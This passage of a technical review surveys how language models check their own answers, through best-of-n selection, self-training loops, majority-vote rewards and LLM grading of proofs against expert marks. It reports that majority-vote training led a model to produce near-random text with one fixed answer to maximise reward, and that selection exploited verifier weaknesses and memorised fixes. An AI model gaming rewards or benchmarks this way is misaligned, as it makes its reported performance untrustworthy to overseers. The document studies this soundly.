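| Gemini 1.5 Pro, MATH | 85% | 92% | 93% | 99% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, AIME | 7% | 27% | 53% | 73% | 70% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, LiveBench Math | 52% | 59% | 68% | 82% | 52% |
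| Gemini 1.5 Pro, LiveBench Reasoning | 45% | 54% | 69% | 98% | 46% |

Weaver recovered at least three quarters of the distance on every benchmark, while majority voting recovered at most a quarter. But GPQA and the two MMLU benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and when 33 models help choose between a few options, they are partly answering the question themselves. The results are therefore better evidence of the value of combining models than of how well a model can check its own work. In the same study, accuracy with self-verification stayed within one point of single-answer accuracy on all four benchmarks.

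Gemini's results show that self-verification can work better than this with enough checking. On difficult MATH problems, repeated checking gave a T of about 86% and an F of 17%. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the full procedure costs about $650 per AIME question, or $200 if the model discards weak solutions early. The 70% AIME result is a rough figure because it comes from one run on 15 questions.

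They also found that, among questions with at least one correct solution, the model chose correctly more often as the number of samples grew, even though more wrong solutions were competing. The ceiling on resampling would not lead one to expect this. They suggest that a larger sample is more likely to include a correct solution that is also clearly written and complete, which a verifier can score highly. More sampling helps as long as the best correct solution improves faster than the most convincing wrong one.

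### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

Much of Gemini's advantage came from comparing close candidates. Self-verification solved 467 of the 500 MATH problems with these comparisons and 457 without them, while majority voting solved 460. Zhao and colleagues argue that two solutions usually diverge near an error, so comparing them indicates where the verifier should check.

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect with proofs, which have no final answer to vote on. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each hard competition problem and chose one, which human experts then graded. A proof picked at random was correct 26% of the time. The chosen proof was correct 36% of the time when o4-mini judged the proofs one by one, and 47% of the time when it ranked them by comparing pairs.

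Two methods judged each proof separately, one with a verdict of correct or incorrect and the other with a mark from 0 to 7. Neither improved with more than about five proofs to choose from, but ranking the proofs against each other kept improving up to eight. One ranking method was a knockout tournament. The other compared each proof with several others and computed a rating from the results, which took more comparisons but did about 3 points better. On a larger set of 134 problems, this rating method raised accuracy by 17 points.

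Part of this advantage may come from judging the strongest candidates more than once. Suppose only one of eight proofs is correct, and the judge accepts correct proofs 80% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time. If the system picks at random among the accepted proofs, it picks the correct one about 42% of the time. Now suppose the system runs a knockout tournament in which the same judge gives a new verdict on each proof in every round, and a coin toss decides the winner when a pair's verdicts match. The correct proof then wins each round 80% of the time and all three rounds 51% of the time. The judge is no more accurate than before, but it has examined each finalist three times. This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent from one verdict to the next. If the judge makes the same mistake every time, repetition doesn't help, and any benefit must come from seeing the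 two proofs side by side.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Even tests, which look like the most trustworthy verifiers, often reject correct programs, though Stroebl and colleagues assumed that they never do. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which engineers had already screened for such faults. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, the faulty ones would make up 16% of the benchmark.

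In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a program that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

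Drawing more samples can make up for a moderately strict test, but when a test requires a name that the problem doesn't state, T is close to zero and more samples mostly add computing cost. Selecting by such a test favors matching the original program over repairing it correctly, and the answers that pass may come from models that remember the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning mentioned a parameter it had learned about from the software's release history.

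OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation after another audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks have serious faults. Some tasks have tests so lenient that incomplete fixes can pass. Human reviewers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and AI agents supervised by humans did so in 4.1%. On these tasks, the measured coverage is too high because it counts incomplete fixes as correct.

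## Training a model on its own verdicts

Best-of-n selection has to draw and check extra samples for every question, which can take a lot of compute. Training can do this work in advance. A developer has the model answer many questions and judge its own answers, then trains it to produce more answers like the ones it accepted. If this works, the trained model's first answer is about as good as the one selection would have picked. The developer can then repeat the process with the new model.

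The training step usually takes one of two forms. In rejection sampling, the developer discards the rejected answers and trains the model to imitate the rest. In reinforcement learning, the verdict serves as a reward, often with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

Known answers can affect this training loop openly, as the source of the reward, or less visibly, when a developer uses them to choose training questions or decide when to stop. A gain that depends on these answers is little evidence of what a model could learn from problems that nobody has solved.

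### What one round can add

Song and colleagues split the result of a round into the gap and an error ε, which measures how far the new model's accuracy is from that of the filtered answers it imitates:

gap − ε ≤ new accuracy − old accuracy ≤ gap + ε.

In the babysitting example, filtering raised accuracy from 60% to 66.7%. One of the three accepted answers is wrong, so a model that imitated them perfectly would be right 66.7% of the time, and more training on the same answers could not improve it.

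A benchmark score can rise by more than the gap for reasons unrelated to checking. This happened with the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen-1.5 on school arithmetic. Before training, some of their right answers did not count because they were not in the format the test required, and training fixed the format. Comparing only the scores before and after training would therefore overstate the gain from self-verification. Practice on easy problems could also help a model with harder ones, but Song and colleagues saw no sign of this.

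### Sharpening

A model's own output contains no information that the model lacks, but Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that training on it can make the model's existing knowledge easier to reach. A model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer can be very hard. Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" to mean any training that concentrates probability on the answers a model already rates most highly.

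Suppose a model begins its answer with the word A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A it chooses evenly among ten continuations, and after B it continues in the same way 90% of the time. The most probable complete answer begins with B and has a probability of 36%, while each answer that begins with A has a probability of 6%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, starts with A and misses the most probable answer. Sampling produces that answer about one time in three. If training raised its probability above one half, greedy decoding would always produce it, because each word in it would also have a probability above one half when the model reached it.

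Huang and colleagues analyse two ways of sharpening. In the first, the model draws N answers to each question and trains on the one it rates highest. The second is reinforcement learning with the rating as the reward and a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. If the rating is the logarithm of an answer's original probability π, the ideal result of this training gives each answer a probability proportional to

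π^(1 + 1/β).

With β = 1, this squares the probabilities and rescales them, so answers with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% end up at 60%, 38% and 2%. With β = 0.25, the same three answers end up at 75%, 25% and almost nothing. If the second answer is the right one, sharpening makes the model less accurate, because the method depends on right answers getting high ratings.

Training a model on its own verdicts also depends on coverage, because the model cannot train on an answer that it never draws. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand takes about a thousand samples to find. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws answers and looks up their probabilities needs about that many. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can need fewer samples for some kinds of model.

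In the experiments, choosing the most probable of 50 answers was more accurate than choosing one at random for every model and task tested, and it often beat greedy decoding. In some cases accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. On school arithmetic with GPT-3.5, selection again exploited a weakness in the verifier. Short answers tend to be more probable, so the method picked answers that contained too little reasoning.

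Huang and colleagues then trained models on the selected answers, using four combinations of model and dataset that had looked promising. Accuracy rose by 19% for Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH, 12% for the same model on logic questions, 9% for Mistral-7B on MATH and 2% for Phi-3.5-Mini on school arithmetic. These are relative increases over the original model with greedy decoding, so a 19% rise would take accuracy from 40% to about 48%. The training used no known answers. But they tried various settings and reported the best version of the model from each run, which they probably identified partly by using known answers.

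### Repeated rounds

Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school arithmetic with four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7B to 72B. The models reasoned in writing before giving a yes-or-no verdict. Their gaps were between 1.8 and 4.1 points before training, and fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds at every size. On the harder MATH problems, the fall took four rounds. With multiple-choice verdicts, the 7B model started with a larger gap of about 7 points, which almost disappeared after one round.

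Training also raised the 7B model's coverage with k samples when k was small and lowered it when k was large. The model became more likely to be right on its first attempt, but there were more questions it never got right in 128 attempts.

A simple calculation reproduces both results. Suppose a model accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones on an easy question. On a hard question, where its usual mistake is convincing, it accepts 30% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. If the model learns to imitate its accepted answers perfectly, each round of training triples the odds of a right answer on the easy question and divides them by three on the hard one.

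| | Easy question | Hard question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Accuracy after three rounds | 96% | 0.4% | 48% |
| Coverage with 128 samples, before | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Coverage with 128 samples, after | 100% | 41% | 70% |
| Gap in points, before | +25.0 | −6.4 | +9.3 |
| Gap in points, after | +2.4 | −0.3 | +1.0 |

The gap nearly disappears even though the model's acceptance rates never change. It shrinks because the answers to each question become almost all right or almost all wrong, so filtering them can improve accuracy very little. A gap that closes during training is therefore not evidence that the model has become worse at verification.

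Song and colleagues tested the cause of the lost coverage by changing the verifier. When they filtered the 7B model's answers with the known solutions, coverage no longer fell, because the model no longer trained on wrong answers. When they used the 72B model as the verifier, coverage at large k still fell. A stronger verifier makes fewer mistakes, but the 7B model still converges on the wrong answers the verifier accepts.

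### How far the gains can go

The gap limits what a single round can add, but the total over many rounds can be larger if the verifier improves along with the generator. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this with a pair of equations inspired by potential energy in physics. Let s be the model's average uncertainty about an answer it samples, meaning minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that answer. Let v be its average uncertainty about an answer it has selected. To select one, the model scores several answers, discards those with low scores and keeps the most probable of the rest, with an adjustment for length. The gap is g = s − v, and Sun and colleagues assume that it drives both quantities down:

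ds/dt = −α(kg − b)

dv/dt = −β(kg − b)

Here t is training time, k and b are constants, and α is larger than β, so the generator improves faster than the verifier. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k, which may be above zero. The generator's total improvement is

α/(α − β) × (first gap − final gap).

If the verifier never improves, β is zero and the generator gains as much as the gap closes. If β is half of α, the generator gains twice as much as the gap closes, because the verifier is improving too. In that case, if the gap shrank from 10 to 2, the generator would improve by 16 and the verifier by 8.

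Exponential curves closely fit Phi-4-mini's uncertainty over ten passes through the training questions. This is a weak test of the theory, since many processes that level off look roughly exponential. Uncertainty is also a poor proxy for correctness, because training makes the selected answers more probable and so should lower uncertainty whether those answers are right or wrong.

The accuracy figures are more informative. Sun and colleagues also ran versions in which answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, replaced some of the model's own selected answers. The table shows accuracy on the training questions. The last column is an average over three schedules for adding DeepSeek-V3's answers.

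| Model and questions | Before training | Own verdicts only | With some DeepSeek-V3 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 30.3% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 73.4% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 36.0% | 49.2% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 63.1% | 88.7% | 87.9% |

The models gained 13 to 26 points from training on their own verdicts. Better formatting may account for some of this, as it did for Song and colleagues' smaller models. DeepSeek-V3's answers, which brought in outside information, helped mainly on MATH, where DeepSeek-V3 was right on 60% of problems, well above what the smaller models reached alone. On GSM8K, where it was right 91% of the time, its answers could add little to what the smaller models had already learned. Adding the outside answers early, late or evenly throughout training changed the results by at most 2.2 points, as the equations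 predict.

Sun and colleagues also compared three versions of a 1B model at different stages of training. The version with the least specialised training improved itself fastest, and the one that had already gone through reinforcement learning improved itself slowest. This agrees with the earlier finding that reasoning post-training reduces how much a model gains from checking its own answers.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

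A model can also supply its own reward without giving any verdicts. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each problem 32 times and received a reward for every answer that matched the most common one. This is another kind of sharpening, in which an answer's rating is the total probability of the solutions that lead to it. The reward is the same as one based on ground truth when the most common answer is correct, but it penalizes correct answers when the most common answer is wrong.

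The researchers trained the model on three sets of problems and tested it on recent problems from AIME and AMC, another school competition. With each training set, peak accuracy was about double the original model's. With two of the sets, MATH and older AIME problems, the peak was about as high as when the reward was based on known answers. With the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 mostly harder problems, the model's final performance was about 75% of what training with known answers produced.

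In long training runs on DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on known answers kept improving the model. The majority-vote reward rose sharply as accuracy fell, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This earns the maximum reward, since all 32 answers are rewarded when they agree. Training on MATH for more than two passes also ended in a collapse.

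Part of the problem was that the votes came from the model being trained, so training also changed the verifier. When the researchers took the majority answers once from the original model and kept them fixed, training was stable and worked about as well. Giving the same stock answer every time then got little reward, because it matched few of the fixed answers. That training worked about as well with fixed answers suggests that the original model's majority answers already contained most of the useful signal, as the sharpening account would predict.

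The researchers also prevented the collapse by training only on the easiest third of the problems. Performance then kept improving over three passes and reached about the same level as training on the whole set with known answers. They selected the easy problems by how often the model was right and, separately, by how large its majorities were. The second method needs no known answers. Stopping early also works, but it requires a small set of problems with known answers to show when accuracy peaks. The doubled accuracy is such a peak, so a developer without known answers might not have been able to stop there.

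The model did not collapse when the researchers trained it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without giving it the correct answers. This kind of reinforcement learning compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, so a problem stops contributing to training once all the model's answers to it agree. A large training set keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still differ. Accuracy on the 30 problems soon levelled off, and across the test sets the trained model's majority answers were only slightly better than the original model's.

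Some of the early gain may not have depended on the votes. The project page for *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* cites Shao and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning with spurious rewards can also improve some models. Training the same model on random rewards would show how much of the gain depended on the votes.

### Learning to check from known answers

Chen and colleagues used a similar loop, but rewarded the model copies using reference answers, both those that learned to solve problems and those that learned to judge their own solutions. They found that learning to check also improves solving, but the reward came from the reference answers, so this is not an example of a model improving through its own verdicts.

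Learning to solve problems improved the 7B model's verdicts almost as much as learning to check solutions did, which weakens the claim that learning to solve does not bring better checking. The test also used another model's solutions, so it did not measure self-verification. Accuracy alone can't show whether a copy got better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones or just accepted more solutions.

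The evidence that learning to check improves a model's solving comes mainly from the 1.5B model. With majority voting, it solved 52.2% of a set of 500 MATH problems before training, 54.2% after learning to solve and 55.2% after learning to check. Chen and colleagues then let each copy's verdicts on its own solutions influence the vote. The score rose to 56.4% for the copy that had learned to check and fell to 53.0% for the copy that had learned to solve. Each change is only six problems, but the direction makes sense, because training with known answers had made the first copy's verdicts useful on new problems where no known answers were available.

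To test more directly how checking might help a model solve problems, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the 7B model's partial solutions to 1,545 problems. They then asked each copy to continue from the flawed solutions. The copy that had learned to check reached the right answer more often than the original model or the copy that had learned to solve.

Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best average results. Compared with training only to solve, it raised accuracy from 20.2% to 22.7% in the 1.5B model, from 28.5% to 29.4% in the 3B model and from 38.9% to 40.3% in the 7B model. Mixing both goals into every training step was less effective, and the 7B model did worse with it than with training only to solve.

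### A verifier that grows with the generator

A proof has no final answer that a program could compare with a reference or use in a majority vote. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) presents a model that both writes and checks proofs. DeepSeek trained a verifier to find faults in proofs and added a second check, called meta-verification, so that the verifier less often reported faults that did not exist. It then rewarded the generator for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before submitting them. DeepSeek alternated between improving the verifier and using it to improve the generator, and the resulting model performed strongly on competition mathematics.

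Improving the verifier further required labels for proofs that were increasingly hard to judge. These labels came from spending more computation on verification instead of using human annotators. This applies the self-improvement loop to checking. If a single verdict is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of nine verdicts is right 98% of the time. Training the verifier on majority verdicts can then bring the accuracy of a single verdict closer to 98%. But if the verifier always overlooks a certain kind of error, all nine verdicts will share the mistake, and training will reinforce it.

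Labels made this way contain no information from outside the system. Its standard of correctness still comes from whatever taught the first verifier, so the model's competition results can't be credited to its own verdicts alone. That standard may also become less reliable as the proofs get harder. Rising agreement between the generator and the verifier would not reveal this decline, because majority-vote training produced perfect agreement while accuracy collapsed. Detecting it requires comparing the verifier's judgments with those of experts on the same proofs.

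## Checking mathematical proofs against expert grades

Most proofs have no answer key, and two valid proofs of the same theorem may have almost no lines in common, so a grader has to follow the argument and check each step. One false step can invalidate a proof. If a model writes nine-step proofs and gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, only 39% of its proofs are valid. To test a verifier, researchers need experts to grade the same proofs.

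Checking only the final answer misses many of these failures. Dekoninck and colleagues collected model solutions that ended in the right answer and had experts read the reasoning. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by about 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%, though the two had similar scores on final answers. Of more than 1,700 incorrect proofs, only 114 included a statement that the model hadn't solved the problem, and 109 of those came from o3.

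### Experts and models on the same proofs

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges marked them correct or incorrect. All had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs with probability e, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

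(1 − e)² + e² = 0.904

This gives an error rate of about 5% for each judge. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked a mistake, so most of the remaining wrong labels are probably flawed proofs marked correct.

Dekoninck and colleagues then had models judge a separate test set of 292 proofs. GPT-5 matched the expert label 89.3% of the time with one verdict and 90.8% with a majority vote of five, and the researchers conclude that models judge proofs as well as people do. But the 90.8% measures how often a model agrees with the recorded label on this test set, while the earlier 90.4% measures how often two fallible experts agree with each other on proofs from across the corpus. By the calculation above, experts who agree that often are each right about 95% of the time, so about 5% of the labels are wrong and a perfect grader would match only about 95% of them.

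If GPT-5's errors were independent of the experts', matching 90.8% of the labels would mean that GPT-5, like the experts, was right about 95% of the time. The conclusion may well hold for these proofs, but it depends on that independence. When GPT-5 and an expert miss the same subtle error, their agreement makes both look more accurate than they are. For most of the project, the experts also saw a list of possible problems that o4-mini had written for each proof, which could have made their mistakes more like a model's. However, o4-mini's rate of agreement with the experts did not change noticeably when the lists were introduced.

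Only 36% of the test proofs are correct, so a judge that rejected every proof would score 64%, higher than GPT-4.1's 61%. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) also beat GPT-4.1 with a rule that involves no mathematics. The rule rejects any proof whose problem contains the word "triangle", accepts any other proof that contains a row of three hyphens, and rejects the rest. It scored 65%, because models often fail at geometry and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which are good provers, separate the parts of a proof with hyphens. A small classifier given only a numerical summary of each text scored 75%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 71%. These shortcuts can't explain a score of 90%, but they could account for much of the difference between weaker judges.

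Dekoninck and colleagues trained an 8B model on the expert grades and raised its accuracy from 71% to 84%. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a 30B model on the same grades and tested it on harder proofs, where the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. They also tested it on problems with known answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem so that the model could not use the topic or the author as a clue. On these problems, the share of accepted solutions that were right rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the noise, while T, the share of right solutions accepted, fell from 67% to 17%. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to be strict about style and missing justifications but had become little better at following the mathematics.

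### Models judging their own proofs

The corpus also shows how well four of the models judged their own proofs. Each row of this table covers one model's proofs, and each figure is the percentage of verdicts that matched the expert label.

| Author of the proofs | Gemini 2.5 Pro judging | o4-mini judging | o3 judging | Qwen3-235B judging | Average of the three other judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
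| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4 | 86.9 | 85.9 | 80.0 | 84.3 |
| o4-mini | 87.1 | 81.3 | 84.8 | 81.9 | 84.6 |
| o3 | 91.6 | 83.1 | 76.9 | 79.1 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.6 | 84.1 | 87.8 | 84.4 | 84.2 |

Gemini, o4-mini and o3 were each least accurate when judging their own proofs, scoring 3 to 8 points below the other judges of the same proofs. The last column is nearly constant, so these three models' proofs were not simply harder to judge. Qwen, by contrast, was most accurate on its own proofs.

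This evidence is weaker than it looks. The published margins of error are 3 to 5 points, but 292 proofs leave at most 73 per author on average, which would give margins of 8 or 9 points. The smaller figures may come from counting repeated verdicts on the same proof as separate observations. The table also gives only accuracy, so readers can't tell whether a model accepted its own flawed proofs or rejected its valid ones. Dekoninck and colleagues interpret the result as a failure to recognise mistakes, which fits the findings of other studies of self-verification.

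### Verdicts on single steps

In *Hard2Verify*, mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems. A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake, lacks support or builds on an earlier mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

GPT-5 was the best of 29 verifiers, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on single steps. It reached 89.7% on whole solutions, where a verifier gets credit for rejecting a flawed solution even if it objects to the wrong step. It scored only 70.6% when asked to name the first wrong step, and 76.7% when it judged every step and the first one it rejected was taken as its answer. Some of its correct rejections therefore rest on a mistaken objection. That is a problem for an author who has to repair a proof, though it hardly matters to a developer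 who only wants to filter proofs.

Weaker verifiers failed by accepting nearly everything. The published averages imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the right steps and 86% of the wrong ones. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held at a single point and then treated it as true of the whole polynomial. The open model Seed-OSS-36B approved the step without mentioning the leap. Verifiers that are better at solving such problems tended to catch more errors, which suggests that checking requires some solving ability.

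Giving a verifier more time to reason helped considerably. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss model did not, probably because the model missed the same errors each time.

*Hard2Verify* also compares generation and verification directly. For each solution, the researchers measured the share of steps the model got right and the share of steps it later judged correctly. The second share was nearly always higher, and they conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving. But a model that accepts every step gets the same score on both measures, and when most of a solution's steps are wrong, judging each one by a coin toss gives a higher verification score on average. The comparison therefore shows only that the models rejected more wrong steps than right ones. Showing a gap requires T, the share of right steps accepted, to exceed F, the share of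 wrong steps accepted.

### University mathematics and partial marks

Most olympiad problems need only school mathematics, and their official solutions are widely available. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) instead uses problems from university courses, from analysis to graph theory. Five models attempted 272 problems, and 48 experts, each working in their own field, and seven models graded the proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table shows three of the model judges. Its last column and two of the values of T were calculated from the published rates.

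| Judge | Proofs passed | T | F | Passed proofs that experts also passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 91% | 38.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 88% | 39.6% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 98% | 74.8% | 73% |

GPT-5.2 Pro had the lowest false acceptance rate of the seven judges, but it still passed more than a third of the proofs that experts failed. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was closest to the experts', partly because it failed one in eight valid proofs, which offset some of its mistaken passes. A similar overall pass rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge agrees with experts on individual proofs.

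The judges tended to give higher marks than the experts in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object, but several gave lower marks in complex analysis, where experts let routine steps pass unexplained. Unlike the Open Proof Corpus, Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no tendency for judges to favour models from their own family. But they compared the size of the marks, which can be fair on average even if a judge misses its own family's errors.

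Olympiad graders award marks from 0 to 7, and this is harder to match than a pass or fail. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two graders' marks) / (the same average with the marks paired at random).

One study used 48 flawed proofs, made by planting errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Two experts marked them with a κ of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and were within one mark of each other on 85%. None of the 20 models tested matched the experts. With the official solution and marking scheme, every model in the main comparison had a κ below 0.70. With only the problem and the proof, the best model reached 0.53.

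The first figure is the fairer comparison, because the proofs came from the official solutions and the errors from the marking scheme. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than natural ones, and 48 proofs of six problems are too few to rank the models precisely. Still, the shortfall is consistent across models. It doesn't contradict GPT-5's result on the Open Proof Corpus, because a judge can recognise that a proof is flawed without knowing how many marks to deduct for the flaw.

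### How the question changes the judge

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, published in April 2026, compared how well GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models check olympiad proofs. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini. The small models did worse than the frontier models almost entirely because they accepted more flawed proofs. Their rate of accepting flawed proofs (F) was 13.3 points higher on average, while their rate of rejecting valid proofs was only about one point higher. The paper calls accepting a flawed proof a "false negative", though most others would call it a "false positive".

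The researchers examined how one small model, gpt-oss-120b, came to accept flawed proofs. Sometimes it repeated the faulty reasoning and agreed with it, and sometimes it supplied a missing argument and gave the proof credit for it. They had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, search for prompts that would prevent this, and ended up with 12. One of these uses the model's tendency to fill in missing arguments by asking it to repair the proof, then reject the original if the repair was substantial. At least one of the 12 prompts led the model to the actual error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs. The strictest prompt alone did so in 108.

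Rejecting a proof after a single unfavourable verdict would throw out too many valid ones. The final system therefore collects 12 verdicts, five from a general prompt and seven from specialised ones, and accepts a proof if at least eight are favourable. This raised the small models' balanced accuracy by up to about 9 points, which brought Qwen3.5-35B level with the frontier models. If each verdict had T = 0.8 and F = 0.3, for a balanced accuracy of 75%, and errors were independent, the vote would reach 96%. The real system reached about 85%, so the verdicts must share many errors even when the prompts differ.

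The comparison sets 12 tuned verdicts from a small model against one ordinary verdict from a frontier model, and a similar search might have improved the frontier model too. Still, the result shows that a good part of the small models' deficit came from failing to use abilities they had.

A prompt that improves one model's grading can worsen another's. Mahdavi and colleagues tested three prompts on a lenient 30B Qwen model, using a set of proofs in which few were correct. With a general prompt, 18% of the proofs the model accepted were correct. With a strict step-by-step prompt, 58% were, but the model rejected 13% of the correct proofs. In the April study, the same strict prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27% because the model was already careful and the prompt made it reject valid proofs.

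Changing how a model is asked to grade also helps. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a defence of each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then rate how fair each defence was, returning most often to the promising ones. Compared with taking the majority of 16 ordinary marks, this raised agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B. The method requires an official solution and a marking scheme.

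Gonzalez and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing the prompt made little difference. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks had a correlation of 0.69 with human marks when it used a rubric for experts, and 0.67 when it used a stricter one for students. But the two rubrics differ mainly in what a proof may take for granted, while the prompts in the other studies changed how the model searched for errors. Correlation is also unaffected by a uniform shift in strictness, which is much of what a prompt changes.

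An official solution may matter most to weak judges. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) supplied one with each of 200 olympiad proofs. The open model gpt-oss-120b matched the human pass/fail grade on 87.5% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5%. The difference is within the noise, and gpt-oss-120b cost about a hundredth as much. (Failing every proof would have scored 71.5%.) Without official solutions, the April study had found small models about 10 points behind on similar proofs. Results from the Open Proof Corpus loosely fit this pattern. Adding the official solution lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 0.3 points and raised an 8B model's by 4.7, though neither change is statistically significant.

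A study that finds no generation-verification gap might have found one with a better prompt. If a study finds a large gap after searching for good prompts, that result is partly due to the labelled proofs that guided the search.

### When correct proofs are rare

Mahdavi and colleagues wanted to use GPT-5 to grade proofs automatically and first tried it on the two hardest problems of the 2025 USAMO. The much weaker gpt-oss-120b had written 24 proofs of each, and all 48 contained critical errors. GPT-5, reasoning at length, accepted 7 of them. It therefore graded 41 of 48 correctly, or 85.4% (the paper prints 87.2%), even though every proof it accepted was wrong. Neither giving GPT-5 an official solution nor taking the majority of five verdicts fixed this.

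The false acceptance rate of 15% is based on only 48 proofs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 27%. Many of these proofs had also been chosen through some form of best-of-n selection, so they were probably more convincing than average.

Overall accuracy hides this failure because it depends heavily on the proportion of proofs that are correct. The next table shows how a judge with T = 0.9 and F = 0.15 performs as correct proofs become rarer.

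| Proofs that are correct | Judge's accuracy | Accepted proofs that are correct | Accuracy of rejecting every proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 87% | 77% | 64% |
| 20% | 86% | 60% | 80% |
| 10% | 86% | 40% | 90% |
| 1% | 85% | 6% | 99% |

The judge's accuracy hardly changes from the first row to the last, but its approval goes from fairly good evidence that a proof is correct to almost no evidence. The second row is realistic for research. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites two researchers who used ChatGPT to settle an open question about an optimisation algorithm and found about 80% of its arguments incorrect.

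A stricter acceptance rule lets through fewer wrong proofs but also rejects more correct ones. Grayzel had three cheap models grade 1,000 olympiad proofs, 34% of which human graders had passed. Accepting a proof when at least two models passed it let through 91% of the correct proofs (T) and about 16% of the wrong ones (F, calculated from the published figures). Requiring all three to pass it lowered T to 78% and F to about 7%. About one in seven of the proofs accepted by all three models was still wrong. If only 1% of the proofs had been correct, the same rates would have made about nine in ten of the accepted proofs wrong.

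In that last case, a judge with T = 0.9 would need an F of about 0.1% for 90% of the proofs it accepts to be correct. Showing that F is this low would require testing the judge on about 3,000 flawed proofs with no false acceptances. The Open Proof Corpus contains roughly 2,900 flawed proofs in total, and about 5% of its labels are wrong. Expert grades of this quality can show that a judge is useful for filtering, but not that it is safe to trust when correct proofs are very rare.

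### Problems the judge cannot solve

Models are worse at telling correct proofs from incorrect ones on problems they can't yet solve, where correct proofs are also rarest. Son and colleagues collected 70 research-level problems from mathematics faculty, over half of which no tested model could solve. For each, they gathered four correct and five incorrect model solutions, plus one by the problem's author. As problems got harder for a model, the gap between its scores for correct and incorrect solutions shrank sharply but didn't disappear.

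The alternative tests whether a candidate solution helps the model solve related problems, instead of asking whether the solution is correct. The model reads the candidate as a worked example, then attempts a related problem whose answer is known. The candidate's score is the share of these attempts that succeed, averaged over related problems. A correct solution should contain a method that carries over, while a wrong one should mislead the model or contain too little to help.

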